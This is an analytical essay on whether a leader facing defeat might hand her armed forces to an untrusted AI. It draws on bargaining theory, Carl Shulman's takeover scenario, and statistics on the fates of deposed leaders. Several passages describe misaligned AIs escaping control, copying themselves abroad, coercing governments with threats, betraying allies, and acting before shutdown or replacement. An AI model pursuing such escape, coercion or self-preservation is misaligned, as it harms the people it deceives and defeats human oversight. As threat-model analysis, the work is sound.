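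Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials might tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of an AI if falling behind seemed unacceptable. By contrast, they report that the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of the first atomic test igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. Officials who think defeat is as bad as losing control are in the bottom row of the table above, so MAIM can restrain them only if the sabotage works.

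One objection is that a state could bury its data centres out of reach. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that this would take three to five times as long to build and cost several hundred billion dollars, while leaving the project open to hackers and disloyal staff. The victim could also mistake limited sabotage for the start of a war. To reduce that risk, they suggest that states agree in advance on what each step means, build data centres far from cities and allow inspections, so that they need not guess what a rival is doing. These measures might work between governments with years to arrange them, but a government that expects to fall within weeks is unlikely to admit inspectors.

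They also say that MAIM requires states to keep dangerous AI in the hands of "rational actors". For terrorists and small pariah states, which they consider less predictable, they would limit capabilities instead of trying to influence intentions. However, rationality is the wrong test for deciding whose capabilities to limit, because threats fail even against the president, who is perfectly rational. A stable, well-run government could also need such limits within a few months of fighting a losing war.

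Another reason MAIM fits her case poorly is that it mainly targets large projects to build more powerful AI, which rivals might watch for months, while she would be enlisting a finished system. Her enemies would have to find the computers running it before it turned the war around, and if those computers were in a third country, attacking them could widen the war. The threat of a wider war would not deter her, since her enemies are already trying to take her capital.

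### Who still has something to lose

Few people are in the bottom row of the table. A leader may expect prison rather than death, or think she has some chance of escape, so punishment could still deter her if it were very likely. That is hard to arrange. In Hawaii, a judge's programme called HOPE jailed people on probation briefly but almost immediately whenever they failed a drug test. According to Open Philanthropy, police arrested 21 percent of the people assigned to it for new crimes within a year, compared with 47 percent of a control group. When four other places copied the programme, the difference was only 40 percent against 44. It is also much harder to detect that a wartime government has secretly handed its drones to an AI than that someone on probation has taken drugs.

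Denial does not depend on what the president fears, but other states have to prepare it before she needs the AI. Hendrycks and colleagues propose tracking advanced AI chips and designing them to shut down if someone tampers with them or moves them across a forbidden border. They would also protect a trained AI's files from theft. A company that runs the AI on its own computers could cut off her access. Denial becomes much harder once she has her own copy and the hardware to run it.

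She also can't empower the AI alone. Engineers have to connect it to the drones, officers have to accept its orders, and a company may have to supply it. Most of these people probably expect to survive the war, so a threat that means nothing to her could still frighten them. Her neighbours could promise to prosecute anyone who helps hand over control and spare anyone who refuses. This would give her chief engineer a clear reason to refuse, unless he believes the enemy will kill him too.

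## What an AI can demand from someone who has no alternative

If her engineers agree to connect the AI, the president still has to settle what it will get in return. An AI with no aims of its own could work for her without asking for anything, but one with hidden aims might ask for data centres, robot factories or permanent command of the army. How much it can demand depends largely on what each side would have if the talks failed.

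In 1950 the mathematician John Nash worked out how two rational parties might divide the gains from a deal. He assumed that they would waste nothing and that parties in identical positions would get identical shares. He also assumed that neither the units of measurement nor the removal of options they would not have chosen would change the result. Only one rule meets these conditions. Let *x* be the leader's share and *y* the AI's, and let *d* and *a* be their fallbacks, meaning what each would have without a deal. The two sides then choose the division that makes

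(*x* − *d*)(*y* − *a*)

as large as possible. If they are dividing a fixed amount, and each values its share in proportion to its size, each side gets its fallback plus half the surplus, which is whatever the deal adds to the two fallbacks combined.

Suppose that winning the war together would give them 100 units to divide, in the form of territory, factories and computing power.

| Leader's fallback | AI's fallback | Surplus | Leader gets | AI gets |
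|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0 | 20 | 90 | 10 |
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 80 |

The AI does the same work in every row. It can demand 10 units from the secure leader and 50 from the doomed leader, or 80 if another state would give it 60 for its help.

A doomed leader would probably do even worse than this. The first few units matter far more to her than the last few, because she needs them to survive. If she values her share in proportion to its square root, Nash's rule gives her 33 units instead of 50, or 13 instead of 20 when the AI has another bidder. An even split also assumes that the two sides bargain equally well. If the AI could take three-quarters of the surplus, her 50 units would fall to 25. Bluffing would also be hard, because an AI with access to her communications would know how many weeks she had left.

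Someone who overpays for a house only loses money, but the president would be giving the AI drones, factories and authority, which it would need in order to turn on her. A worse fallback therefore makes her willing to accept a higher chance of betrayal and leads her to hand over more of what makes betrayal possible.

### The offer that Shulman describes

In the 2023 podcast episode *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, Dwarkesh Patel asked Shulman how misaligned AIs could take over the world. In one of Shulman's scenarios, AIs have hacked the computers meant to control them and can send copies of themselves abroad. The United States and its allies lead in AI, so the AIs approach governments that have fallen behind or that the rest of the world shuns, such as China, Russia and North Korea. The AIs ask for buildings, equipment and workers to construct robots or server farms under their own control, and offer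 technology that would let the country catch up in return.

Shulman acknowledges that the two sides would have trouble trusting each other. The AIs could therefore deliver some benefits immediately that the government could check. They could also warn that if the government refused, the leading powers would pull further ahead, or some other government or organisation would take the deal. This warning makes refusing look worse, because the government can no longer expect to keep its present position by doing so. Several lagging states might all prefer that nobody accept, but each might still accept for fear that another would.

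Patel wondered what government would be stupid enough to help an AI build robot armies. He hoped that even China or Russia would refuse such a "faustian bargain", though he could imagine an AI getting around this by posing as a criminal gang that needed servers. Shulman replied that one might hope so, but the AIs would have plenty of arguments. They could point out that they had never elected the officials they were supposed to obey. They could also say that they had nothing against humanity, and promise to treat their helpers well afterwards because doing so would take little effort. He thought such a promise "not totally unbelievable", especially from an AI that negotiated far better than any human politician and had stolen secrets to use.

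The AIs in his account could also threaten a country with a biological weapon, or tell a leader that she will die that day unless she agrees. So an AI can put even a secure leader in the position of someone facing ruin. If it credibly threatens her life, it can push her fallback from 80 to 0, and Nash's rule then gives her 50 units instead of 90.

Patel himself gave an example of a person who deceived shrewd allies for decades. Lyndon Johnson persuaded southern conservatives that he was on their side, and they promoted and funded him. As president he did the opposite of what they expected.

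Shulman offers the Spanish conquest of the Aztec empire as a historical parallel, and credits the comparison to an OpenAI employee. The Aztecs outnumbered the Spaniards by enough to destroy them, but better weapons let the Spaniards win local battles, and these victories attracted allies among peoples who resented Aztec rule. Most of the soldiers who overthrew the empire were local. The Spaniards then gradually subjugated their allies as well. Patel added that the British East India Company spread through India in a similar way, by siding with one kingdom against another.

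These cases show that people have enlisted a dangerous outsider against an enemy they knew and hated, and that the outsider could wait before turning on them. They are weak evidence of how often this happens, because Shulman and Patel chose them for how they ended. The Spaniards' allies also had less warning than the president, who already suspects the AI. Most of the governments in Shulman's scenario are behind but not facing ruin. Patel's doubt seems reasonable for a large, stable state that fears losing a technological race, but less convincing for a leader who expects to be dead within a month.

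### Promises that nobody can enforce

Nash's rule assumes that both sides will keep to the division they agree on. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein explains why AIs and humans might not. He starts from Fearon's point that there is usually a settlement both sides would prefer to war. But a side that is growing stronger will later be able to demand more, and it has no way to bind itself not to. Goldstein expects this commitment problem to be severe with AIs, because their abilities may grow quickly and in sudden jumps.

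The president's case is more extreme, because her side of the bargain is to give the AI power. Suppose they agree to split the 100 units equally, and the AI ends the war holding 90 percent of the armed forces. If it then turned on her, it would have a 90 percent chance of taking everything, and each side would lose 10 units in the fighting. Fighting would be worth 80 units to the AI and nothing to her, so it has no reason to leave her more than 20, whatever it promised.

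A leader with a fallback of 80 should refuse this deal, even if the AI promises her 90. A leader facing execution can expect between 0 and 20. If she thinks betrayal would be no worse for her than execution, she loses nothing by accepting a promise she fully expects the AI to break. So the commitment problem should deter most leaders from such bargains, but it is a much weaker deterrent for someone facing ruin.

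She might also hope that the AI would spare her, since an AI that controlled a country's factories could support one retired president with a tiny fraction of their output. But resistance could form around a former head of state, so keeping her alive might be riskier for the AI than it looks.

### Paying in stages

The president could hand over her forces a few at a time, after each success. At first this protects her, since an AI that cheated early would gain little and lose everything it expected to receive later, but the protection weakens with each transfer. Suppose the AI's chance of winning a fight against her equals its share of the forces, and that fighting still reduces its payoff by 10 units. If she has promised it 50 units, it does better by betraying her once it holds more than 60 percent of the forces.

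If a leader has promised the AI only 10 units, it would gain by fighting once it held more than 20 percent. Better terms for the leader therefore give the AI a reason to break them sooner. An AI that expects 80 units would not gain by fighting until it held more than 90 percent, but by then it would already have most of what it could win.

These thresholds help the president only if she stops before reaching them. If she plans to give the AI everything eventually, a patient AI will serve her well until then. The immediate benefits in Shulman's account don't prove loyalty either. Stopping early is safer, but then she has to win the war with an AI that controls only part of her army. Handing over power in stages also takes time, and with three weeks left she has time for very few stages.

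### Bargains struck in distress at sea

Sailors have long faced a similar problem, because a ship's crew in danger may depend on a single rescuer, who can name almost any price. On 2 August 1849 the American whaler *Richmond*, with her hold nearly full after three years at sea, ran onto rocks near the Bering Strait. Her crew reached a barren shore, but they expected the ice to close in within 15 to 20 days. The nearest port where they could trade was 5,000 miles away in Hawaii, so their only hope was rescue by other whalers.

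The captain of the *Richmond* held an auction the next day. The buyers were the captains of three nearby ships, one of whom was his brother, and the wreck sold for $5. Two of the ships each carried off 700 or 800 barrels of oil and a large quantity of whalebone. When they got home, the *Richmond*'s owners sued for the cargo, and the dispute reached the US Supreme Court as *Post et al. v. Jones et al.* The buyers' lawyer argued that the captain had no other way to save anything, since nobody in those waters carried cargo for hire. The owners' lawyer replied that the captain had been willing to give away the whole cargo for a quick passage home. If so, he was paying for his rescue with other people's property, just as the president would be if she gave away her country's factories.

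When the Supreme Court decided the case in January 1857, it agreed that a captain may sell his cargo in an emergency, but only where there is a market and buyers compete. It did not extend that power to a captain who sold to the one person able to save his crew, as "the price of safety". It treated the buyers as rescuers who had earned a reward. They kept half the value of what they had saved, and the owners had to pay them for carrying the other half from Hawaii to New York. Nash's rule would also give a rescuer half if neither side had a fallback, but the Court did not follow a formula. It said that the reward should suit the circumstances.

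Other courts have taken a similar view. In the English case of *The Port Caledonia and The Anna* (1903), the master of a tug demanded £1,000 before he would pass a rope to a ship in danger. The court set the agreement aside and awarded him much less. A judge of Canada's Exchequer Court wrote in 1896 that he would always be inclined to set aside a contract in which rescuers had extorted excessive payment from a vessel in distress. But courts do not cancel every such agreement. One ruling in the American Federal Cases presumed that a rescue contract was fair unless its challengers could show otherwise.

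In ordinary contract cases, judges look mainly at how someone came to agree, but in cases about rescue at sea they also consider whether the terms were fair, as Lennox-King explains in *Laying the Mark to Port and Starboard*. The law has to protect people in distress without discouraging rescuers, so judges reduce an unfair price but still grant a generous reward.

No court could give the president this kind of relief. A judge might declare her bargain with the AI void, but the AI would still have the drones. The whalers had to sell their oil in New York, where a judge could make them share the money. An AI that holds an army and its own factories may never need to bring anything to a place where a court can enforce its rulings.

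### What the AI stands to lose

The president may have more leverage than the last row of the table suggests, because an AI can also face something like ruin. Salib and Goldstein (2026) point out in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that an AI is legally the property of the company that made it. That company has strong reasons to shut down or reprogram a system whose goals differ from its own. An AI that expects this may have a fallback worth close to zero. Shulman adds that some AIs might want to act before newer models replace them. If the AI is as short of time as the president, it can't hold out for 80 units.

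A desperate AI will accept less for its help, but it may also be harder to restrain. Salib and Goldstein note that threatening an AI with further penalties would do little to deter it if it already expects people to turn it off. Neighbours who threatened to delete such an AI for helping the president would have the same difficulty deterring it as they have deterring her.

Competition would do more to reduce what the AI can demand from her. If a second AI offered to do the same work for 10 units, she could keep 90 by hiring it, and Nash's rule would then give the first AI only 5. But rival AIs might secretly cooperate, and Shulman thinks it would be very hard to stop them communicating. Even if they did compete, the winner would have agreed to such poor terms that it would soon gain more by betraying her.

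The AI also needs electricity, chips and people to repair its machines. Shulman regards large server farms as a weak point early in a takeover, because they are easy to find and attack. The president could have people she trusted run her power stations and threaten to cut the supply. This threat would weaken as robots took over the work. It might stop working sooner if the AI expected her government to fall within weeks, because the AI could look for electricity elsewhere, perhaps from the army about to defeat her.

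An AI that wanted other governments to accept similar offers would have a reason to treat her well in public. But Shulman observes that the more an AI can strengthen its allies, the fewer of them it needs. It might stop caring about its reputation once it had enough support.

### Deals designed to last

Salib and Goldstein want to give AIs and humans a lasting reason not to attack each other. In their model, each side gets 3,000 points if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side scores higher by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties acting rationally reach a result that is worse for both than if they had cooperated.

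They doubt that an obvious remedy, a promise never to delete AIs, would work. Suppose people made AIs work for them but treated them well enough that the AIs got 1,500 points and humans 3,500. The AIs would do better by obeying than by fighting for 1,000, and humans would do better than the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AIs alone. If there were only 3,999 points to divide instead of 5,000, no division would satisfy both, because the AIs would still need more than 1,000 and the humans more than 3,000. Humans would also give something up every day they kept the promise, and the AIs would expect them to break it eventually.

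Salib and Goldstein would instead let AIs own property, make contracts and sue. People might, for example, give an AI computing power in exchange for a cure for a cancer. Courts could enforce each trade because it would be small, and both sides would want to keep trading because both would gain. If the expected value of future trades is high enough, a side that expects the other to stay peaceful does better by staying peaceful too. But a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, so the two also need a way to reassure each other.

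The argument requires that people have something to sell to AIs. Salib and Goldstein argue that AIs might pay humans to maintain their servers even if AIs could do it better, as long as the AIs had more valuable uses for their time and computing power. They concede that giving AIs rights would do little good if this stopped being true, and that an AI strong enough to reliably overpower humanity might need nothing from people. They also oppose giving AIs a right to improve themselves, copy themselves or keep their activities private, because each could upset the balance of power.

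Some writers have taken the idea further. *Beyond Control*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that relying only on guardrails and duties for safety could be dangerously unstable. Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* argues for the same rights on economic grounds, saying they would help people benefit from the growth that AI workers could bring. Goldstein's work on war suggests other measures, including limiting how fast AI capabilities grow, measuring those capabilities better and giving AIs a place in democratic politics.

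The points in Salib and Goldstein's model are illustrative, and nobody has measured what a real AI would gain from trade or war. The model also treats humanity as a single player, whereas the president is one person with her own interests and might make a deal that everyone else would want to prevent. Salib and Goldstein accept that humans and AIs could not simply sign a contract not to destroy each other, because if one side broke it, nobody would be left to sue. A president who hands over most of her army in three weeks has the same problem, and she has no prospect of a long series of small trades.

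Her neighbours might do better to compete with the AI's offer. In the example, the AI's promise of 50 units was worth at most 20 to her, because she could not make it deliver the rest. Safe exile worth 25 would be a better deal if she believed in it. Governments also have a commitment problem, since a country that shelters her today may hand her over to a foreign court after its next election. But a government that wants other defeated leaders to accept exile in future has good reason to keep its word. Unlike the AI, it also would not need her army in order to make the offer.

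## What happens to leaders who lose: the statistical record

How dangerous a bargain the president should accept depends largely on *D*, the outcome she expects if she refuses. Her enemy says it will execute her, and one way to judge how likely that is is to look at what happened to earlier leaders who lost. Their fates also suggest how many leaders could ever be in her position. If defeated leaders usually retire or flee, few will be, and some of those who think they are doomed will be wrong.

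Goemans, Gleditsch and Chiozza, in *Introducing Archigos*, describe a dataset of 3,025 periods in office across 188 countries from 1875 to 2004. It lists whoever actually held power, so Rafael Trujillo counts as ruler of the Dominican Republic from 1938 to 1942, although he was not formally president then.

An exit from office is regular if it follows the country's rules and customs, as when a leader loses an election or reaches a term limit. It is irregular if it breaks them, usually through force or the threat of force. Direct removal by another state, as in a successful invasion, is a separate category. A coup that foreigners arranged but local soldiers carried out, such as the overthrow of Mohammad Mossadeq in Iran, counts as irregular.

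Goemans and his co-authors then record the worst thing that happened to each leader in the following year. House arrest counts as prison, and refuge in a foreign embassy counts as exile.

| How the leader lost office | Leaders | Unpunished | Exile | Prison | Death |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular exit | 1,893 | 93% | 5% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Irregular exit | 567 | 19% | 43% | 18% | 20% |
| Deposed by another state | 72 | 22% | 54% | 22% | 1% |

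Of the 1,893 leaders who left office by the rules, only 38 (2 percent) were imprisoned or killed, compared with 216 of the 567 who left irregularly (38 percent). Exile is the most common fate in the second group. It is debatable whether exile should be counted with prison and death, because a leader who can expect to live comfortably abroad still has plenty to lose by handing her army to an untrusted AI.

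The one-year limit excludes some punishments. Goemans and colleagues chose it to avoid counting punishments for things a leader did after leaving office. Augusto Pinochet therefore appears as unpunished, because British police arrested him more than eight years after he stepped down. Saddam Hussein's capture in December 2003 counts, but his execution three years later does not. The deaths, however, include leaders assassinated in office, some of whom may have been in no political danger beforehand.

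To apply these shares to the president's lottery, suppose she values an unpunished life out of office at 50, exile at 40, prison at 10 and execution at 0, with rescue at 100 and betrayal at 0 as before. The average fate of the 72 leaders deposed by another state is worth 35 to her. If that is her default, she should accept at most about 1.9 chances of betrayal for each chance of rescue, which is far from accepting any odds, however bad. For the leaders who fell irregularly, the average is worth about 28 and the limit is about 2.5.

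The president knows details of her own situation that an average doesn't reflect. The enemy has made an explicit threat, and she may be unable to leave the capital, whereas many of the 39 leaders who went into exile presumably got out in time. But only one of the 72 died within a year, so she has some reason to question whether the enemy means what it says.

### The danger from a leader's own army

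Archigos also records who forced leaders from office after 1918. Of about 500 irregular or foreign removals, the country's own armed forces carried out 260, rebels 54, and other states, through force or threats, 45. Sudduth notes in *Who punishes the leader?* that leaders in civil wars face threats from inside the regime as well as from the rebels. A losing president therefore has to watch her own generals at least as carefully as the enemy.

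In *Which Way Out?*, Goemans (2008) explains why defeat makes a coup more likely. Officers who performed badly expect the army to be reorganised at their expense, and a peace treaty may shrink the army. Everyone also learns at the same time that the leader has failed, so each plotter can be more confident that others will join. After Greece lost its war with Turkey, a military revolt in 1922 forced out King Constantine I, and the new rulers executed five politicians and a general.

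Goemans suggests that such a coup may itself be a gamble for resurrection, in which the officers try to save their careers. So an AI might be able to tempt not only the president but also a disgraced general with access to the drones, who might make the same calculation for himself.

An AI that commanded the drones could protect her from her own officers as well as from the enemy, and a ruler who feared a coup might want that protection even in peacetime. But it would have a serious drawback, because she would need those same officers if she ever had to take the drones back.

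### How much defeat adds

To measure the effect of defeat, Goemans followed 2,130 leaders from 164 countries between 1919 and 2003. He used a competing risks model to estimate separately how likely a leader was, at any given moment, to lose office by the rules and by force. The model controlled for factors including economic growth, the leader's age and the type of regime.

He found that defeat had no significant effect on regular exits but a very large effect on irregular ones. His estimate implies that losing a war multiplies the risk of an irregular exit by about eight in the first year, other things being equal, with a plausible range of about four to sixteen. He assumed that the effect then fades, so that a defeat has half its original weight in the second year and one-third in the third year.

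The table below uses his estimates for leaders who took power irregularly. It compares those who stayed at peace with those who started a war in their first year and lost it. The last column is a rough calculation that multiplies the risk after defeat by 40 percent, the share of irregularly removed leaders in his data who went to prison or died.

| Regime | Risk of irregular removal within five years, at peace | The same risk after starting and losing a war | Rough chance of prison or death after defeat |
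|---|---|---|---|
| Parliamentary democracy | 8% | 19% | 7% |
| Presidential democracy | 14% | 30% | 12% |
| Autocracy | 21% | 43% | 17% |
| Mixed regime | 33% | 62% | 25% |
| Regime in transition | 36% | 66% | 26% |

Even in mixed regimes, which combine features of democracy and autocracy, only about a quarter of defeated leaders would end up in prison or dead by this estimate. Autocrats who lose a war are more likely than not to avoid removal by force for at least five years. Saddam Hussein stayed in power for twelve years after losing the Gulf War in 1991. The figures in the last column could be too low, because people may treat a leader who lost a war more harshly than one who fell in an ordinary coup. But the true figures would have to be several times higher for defeat alone to put the typical leader in the president's position.

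Winning a war protects leaders less than one might expect. Goemans found only weak evidence that victory lowers the risk of leaving office by the rules, and no significant effect on irregular removal, although few leaders won wars and the estimates are very uncertain. Winston Churchill lost an election in 1945, within weeks of Germany's surrender. His defeat hardly matters for the argument from ruin, because he went home safely. But a leader whose own army wants her gone cannot assume that beating a foreign enemy will save her. If the AI can win the war but not prevent a coup, it is less likely to rescue her than its military skill suggests.

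### Why some losers fight on

Goemans argued in an earlier book, *War and Punishment* (2000), that leaders of semi-repressive regimes are the most likely to continue a losing war. These regimes keep many people out of politics but cannot reliably crush opposition. Their leaders expect severe punishment for a moderate defeat as well as for a disastrous one.

In an invented example, three leaders are losing a war, and each could settle now for a moderate defeat. A leader who fights on has a one-in-ten chance of victory, worth 100, and otherwise suffers a disaster.

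A dictator who can suppress any protest about a moderate defeat values settling at 70 and disaster at 0. Fighting on is worth only 10 to her, so she settles. A democratic leader expects voters to remove her from office but not to punish her further. If she values settling at 50 and disaster at 40, fighting on is worth 46, so she settles too. The leader of a semi-repressive regime expects to die after either a moderate defeat or a disaster. Settling is worth nothing to her and fighting on is worth 10, so she fights.

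All three face the same odds, but the semi-repressive leader is the only one whom concessions would not protect. The president is in a similar position if her enemy intends to hang her whether she surrenders the capital today or loses it in three weeks.

Goemans's main cases come from the First World War. He reports that the chance of losing office could not by itself explain why leaders kept fighting for four years. When he also considered what leaders expected to happen to them after losing office, he could explain why those of Germany and Russia continued a war they knew they were losing.

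Goemans's later figures fit this theory less neatly than they appear to. Leaders of mixed regimes face a much higher risk after defeat than autocrats, but the statistical model behind the table applies the same multiplier to every type of regime, so the difference arises because leaders of mixed regimes were in more danger to begin with. When Goemans analysed the regimes separately, defeat in war raised the risk of irregular removal for all of them, including dictatorships. He also recorded only whether a leader won, lost or drew, so these data cannot show whether a moderate defeat brings the same punishment as a disaster, which is central to the theory.

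Debs and Goemans extended the idea to explain why wars start. They report that their model successfully predicts which kinds of non-democratic regime become involved in war. It also offers an explanation for why democracies rarely fight each other. A democratic leader's hold on office depends relatively little on the result of a war, and she fares relatively well after losing office, so she has less to lose by making concessions. That would make leaders of stable democracies unlikely to take the president's gamble, at least while they trusted their opponents to let them retire.

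### When the gamble makes things worse

Goemans thinks his results contradict Downs and Rocke's model, in which a leader who is about to lose office has nothing more to fear from defeat in war. A leader who expects to lose an election and go home still has much to fear, because defeat in war exposes her to a coup, and 80 percent of the leaders who lost office irregularly suffered exile, prison or death. On his account, gambling on a war makes sense mainly for leaders who already expect to lose office by force.

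For those leaders, starting a conflict may even help. In Goemans's data, starting one was associated with a risk of irregular removal about 65 percent lower that year, possibly because troops at the front are badly placed to stage a coup. This is only a correlation, and leaders may prefer to start conflicts when they feel secure at home. Goemans acknowledges that his model does not account for such choices.

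Idi Amin's invasion of Tanzania in 1978 shows both the attraction and the danger of going to war to hold on to power. Uganda's economy was collapsing and Amin had begun to purge his inner circle. After his vice-president was hurt in a suspicious car accident, two elite regiments loyal to the man revolted. Amin crushed the revolt and sent soldiers into Tanzania after the survivors who had fled there. Uganda's exiled former president, Milton Obote, called the invasion a "desperate measure" to save Amin from the consequences of failed plots against his own army. Tanzanian troops later found 120 Ugandan soldiers dead in the bush where no Tanzanian forces had fought. Their commanders concluded that Amin's side had executed mutineers and dumped the bodies there to make them look like battle casualties.

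Amin's invasion of Tanzania may have kept him in power a little longer, but it also brought a Tanzanian army to Kampala. The mistake harmed him less than it would have harmed most leaders because he could still flee into exile. An untrusted AI could also rescue a leader from a coup and then become a worse threat than the plotters, but she might not be able to flee.

### Leaders who carry the blame for a civil war

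Most of this evidence concerns heads of state. *Leader Incentives and the Termination of Civil War* (Prorok, 2013) also covers rebel commanders, using a random sample of civil wars worldwide between 1980 and 2010. It compares culpable leaders, whom their followers and opponents hold responsible for the war, with leaders who can more easily avoid blame. It uses statistical models to estimate how each war was likely to end.

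When a war went badly, culpable leaders were more likely to be punished. They were also less likely to make concessions, and wars were less likely to end while they were in charge. Their wars ended more often in major victory or total defeat. This pattern is what one would expect if they kept gambling until they won or lost everything.

Prorok presents a detailed case study of the Angolan rebel leader Jonas Savimbi. Talks in 1989 and peace agreements in 1991 and 1994 failed to end the war, and Savimbi refused to give up even as his prospects shrank. Government troops killed him in February 2002, and within weeks his movement signed a ceasefire that lasted. Prorok argues that his vulnerability to punishment played a critical part in the failure of the earlier settlements. She also considers rival explanations based on money, weak security guarantees and the balance of power. Savimbi's forces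 were close to defeat when he died, so their weakness could account for much of the peace that followed.

If Prorok is right, the president's colleagues may have an option that she lacks, which is to replace her with someone nobody blames for the war. The new leader might be able to surrender and live, and would then have much less reason to turn to an untrusted AI. But the president would see being replaced as a coup, and if she learned of the plan early enough, it could push her towards the bargain with the AI that her colleagues hoped to avoid.

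### What the record cannot settle

Even a strong link between punishment and fighting on would not show that the threat of punishment makes leaders fight on. A leader who has massacred his opponents has made enemies who want him dead, and he may also care less about how many people die in a last gamble. His character could then explain both his punishment and his persistence. Fighting on may also lead to punishment, because victims of an extra year of war have more to avenge. Archigos records what happened to leaders, but the president's choice depends on what she thinks will happen to her. If a leader feared punishment but was never in real danger, these data would not show her fear.

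Several of these studies also share an author and much of their data. *Introducing Archigos* and *Which Way Out?* give nearly identical figures for what follows an irregular exit because they count many of the same leaders, so their agreement adds little confidence in the figures.

Dictators sometimes give up power safely. Goemans and colleagues list 56 transitions to democracy since 1974 and find that only 16 of the outgoing rulers went to prison or into exile. Many of those transitions probably happened because the ruler felt safe enough to allow them, so they are weaker evidence of what a cornered dictator should expect.

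In a few countries, by contrast, almost any leader could expect ruin. In Haiti, 64 percent of former leaders suffered some punishment. Between 1908 and 1915, a mob dragged one of them out of the French legation and tore him to pieces, and another died when a bomb blew up his palace. Goemans and colleagues wonder why anyone would want the job. They suggest that staying out of power could be just as dangerous, because whoever held it might persecute a rival. Where that is true, an opposition leader or rebel commander may be as close to ruin as the president, and might find an AI's offer just as tempting.

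### Recent falls from power

Exile has been the second most common fate of former leaders over the past 140 years, according to Krcmaric's *I'll Be Back?*. Governments often like it because it gives a besieged ruler a way out. Krcmaric quotes John Bolton, then the American national security adviser, hoping that Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, would take "a long, quiet retirement" on a distant beach.

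Bashar al-Assad of Syria fought a civil war for more than thirteen years, but when rebels reached Damascus in December 2024, he flew to Russia, which gave him asylum. Although he had few scruples and many enemies, he chose not to make a last stand, probably in part because a powerful ally was ready to take him in.

Sheikh Hasina resigned as prime minister of Bangladesh in August 2024, after weeks of protests that her government had tried to put down by force, and fled to India. In November 2025 a tribunal in Dhaka sentenced her to death in her absence for crimes against humanity, and Bangladesh has asked India to send her back. Because the sentence came more than a year after her fall, her fate would still count as exile under the rules of Archigos.

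Maduro never went into exile. In January 2026 American forces seized him in Caracas and flew him to New York to face drug charges. Three prominent cases can't show how often leaders fall, but the next embattled ruler will know about all of them. Hasina's sentence in particular may make an offer of exile less convincing, since her safety now depends on whether India keeps refusing to hand her over.

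## Whether doomed leaders still care what happens after them

Even if the enemy means to hang the president and no country will take her in, the lottery has counted only what happens to her. It gives no value to the people an AI might kill after betraying her. Suppose that she cares about them at least a little. Let *L* be the harm a betrayal does to other people, and let *w* be the weight she gives a stranger's welfare compared with her own. She should then gamble only if

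*r*(*V* − *D*) − *c*(*D* − *B*) > *w* × *c* × *L*

The left side is what she expects to gain for herself, and the right side is the harm she expects to do to others, scaled by how much she cares about them.

Suppose a leader faces execution and thinks betrayal would be no worse for her, so *D* and *B* are both 0. Rescue is worth 100 to her, and the AI has a 10 percent chance of saving her and a 50 percent chance of betraying her. If she ignores everyone else, the gamble is worth 10 and she should accept. Now suppose that a betrayal would kill all 8 billion people, and that each life counts for 100. The right side is then *w* × 0.5 × 800 billion, which exceeds 10 when *w* is above one in 40 billion.

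At that weight, she would regard the death of everyone else on Earth as a fifth as bad as her own. If she thought it even a quarter as bad, she should refuse the gamble. This is the strongest objection to the simple model, because it holds even if she has nothing left to lose personally.

### Why a leader who cares might still accept

A doomed leader may not believe that a betrayal by the AI would kill everyone. But if she values each stranger's life at a millionth of her own, she should empower the AI only if the chance of that happening is below one in 40,000. Few people can tell a chance of one in 40,000 from one in a hundred, and a leader who badly wants to be rescued may treat both as zero.

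The calculation also assumes that 8 billion deaths are 8 billion times as bad as one, but people often don't respond to large numbers this way. In a survey from the early 1990s, the economist William Desvousges and his colleagues asked separate groups what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. Suppose the president's concern rises by one point each time the number of deaths grows tenfold. Everyone's death would then rate about 10 points, and since it would take 20 to stop her, she should accept the gamble. Hypothetical payments for birds are weak evidence of how a head of state would think about human extinction, but they suggest a leader could sincerely care about strangers and still risk all their lives.

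A leader may also think her own people are doomed. If the enemy intends to massacre her 10 million citizens, they would die even without a betrayal by the AI, so the chance to save them is a reason to gamble. An impartial leader should still refuse. A 10 percent chance of saving 10 million people would save a million lives on average, while a 50 percent chance of killing everyone else would cause about 4 billion deaths on average. To accept for her citizens' sake, she would have to value each of them about 4,000 times as much as a foreigner.

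Some leaders might rather see everyone lose than see a rival win. Suppose the president puts a value of 30 on seeing the AI destroy her enemy, even if it destroys her too. The gamble is then worth 25 to her instead of 10, but the weight at which she should refuse rises only from one in 40 billion to one in 16 billion. Hatred of an enemy can't outweigh concern for the rest of humanity unless that concern is almost zero.

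### Lee in 1865 and Japan in 1945

By the morning of 9 April 1865, Union forces had surrounded the Confederate general Robert E. Lee in Virginia. His artillery chief, Edward Porter Alexander, urged him to scatter the army into the woods with its weapons instead of surrendering. Emerging Civil War's *Stacking Arms "What Ifs?"* (2025) quotes Alexander's guess that two-thirds of the men would get away. Alexander hoped the delay would bring foreign recognition or exhaust the North.

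Lee refused. According to Emerging Civil War's *Lee and Guerrilla Warfare* (2017), he replied that men without rations or discipline would have to rob to live, and that the country would need years to recover. He said younger men might fight on as guerrillas, but the only dignified course for him was to surrender and "take the consequences of my actions".

It is hard to tell how much Lee's concern for others mattered, because he also had practical reasons to refuse a guerrilla war. The historian Bert Dunkerly argues that such a war could not have won independence without territory, supplies or a foreign backer. Another historian, Dan Davis, thinks the army could have dispersed, since some of Lee's cavalry had already slipped away, but that the men could not have kept fighting for long. Davis puts more weight on Lee's sense of honour and on the suffering of civilians, and reports that Lee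 told an aide that fighting on would be "cruel". If Lee thought the plan had no chance, he would have refused it however little he cared about civilians. But southern resistance wore down the North's will during Reconstruction, so the plan may not have been hopeless.

Lee was also in much less danger than the president. In his farewell order, which appears in *Recollections and Letters of General Robert E. Lee*, he told his officers and men that the terms allowed them to go home. The best-known account of his talk with Alexander comes from Alexander, who wrote it decades later.

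The title of American Heritage's *In one momentous decision, Robert E. Lee spared the United States years of divisive violence* gives Lee's choice great importance. But he surrendered only 30,000 troops, while 90,000 others remained at large under General Joseph E. Johnston, according to NC Civil War Center's *What Lee and Grant didn’t bother to debate*. Lee spoke of protecting southerners, so the case can't show how he would have weighed the lives of strangers abroad.

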